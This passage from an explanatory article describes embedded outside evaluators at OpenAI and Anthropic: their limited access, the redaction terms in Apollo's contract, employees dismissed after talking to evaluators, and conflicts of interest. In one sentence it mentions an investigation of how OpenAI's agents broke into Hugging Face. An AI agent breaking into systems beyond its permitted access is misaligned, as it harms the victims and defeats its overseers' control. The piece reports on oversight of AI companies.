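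The arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo's team may interview, and that Transluce sees only models, documents and researchers approved in advance. A researcher quoted in Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

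Apollo's terms with OpenAI, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, resemble the test ban treaty's rules on refused access. OpenAI may remove confidential information from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then explain how the removal weakens its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined.

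These projects had only just begun in November 2026. The earlier investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face gives some idea of what short visits can achieve. Mother Jones reports that two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. They published their findings, but they had too much material to read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

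Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak, which would make interviews less informative.

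Money is another possible source of pressure. Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody who does other significant business with an AI company should evaluate it.

Embedded evaluators are available now and can notice problems that nobody thought to write a test for. That makes them useful to a company that wants outside scrutiny or a government that supervises its own industry. Rival states would find them much harder to accept, because an American evaluator who spent four months in a Chinese laboratory could bring home its training methods without copying any files.
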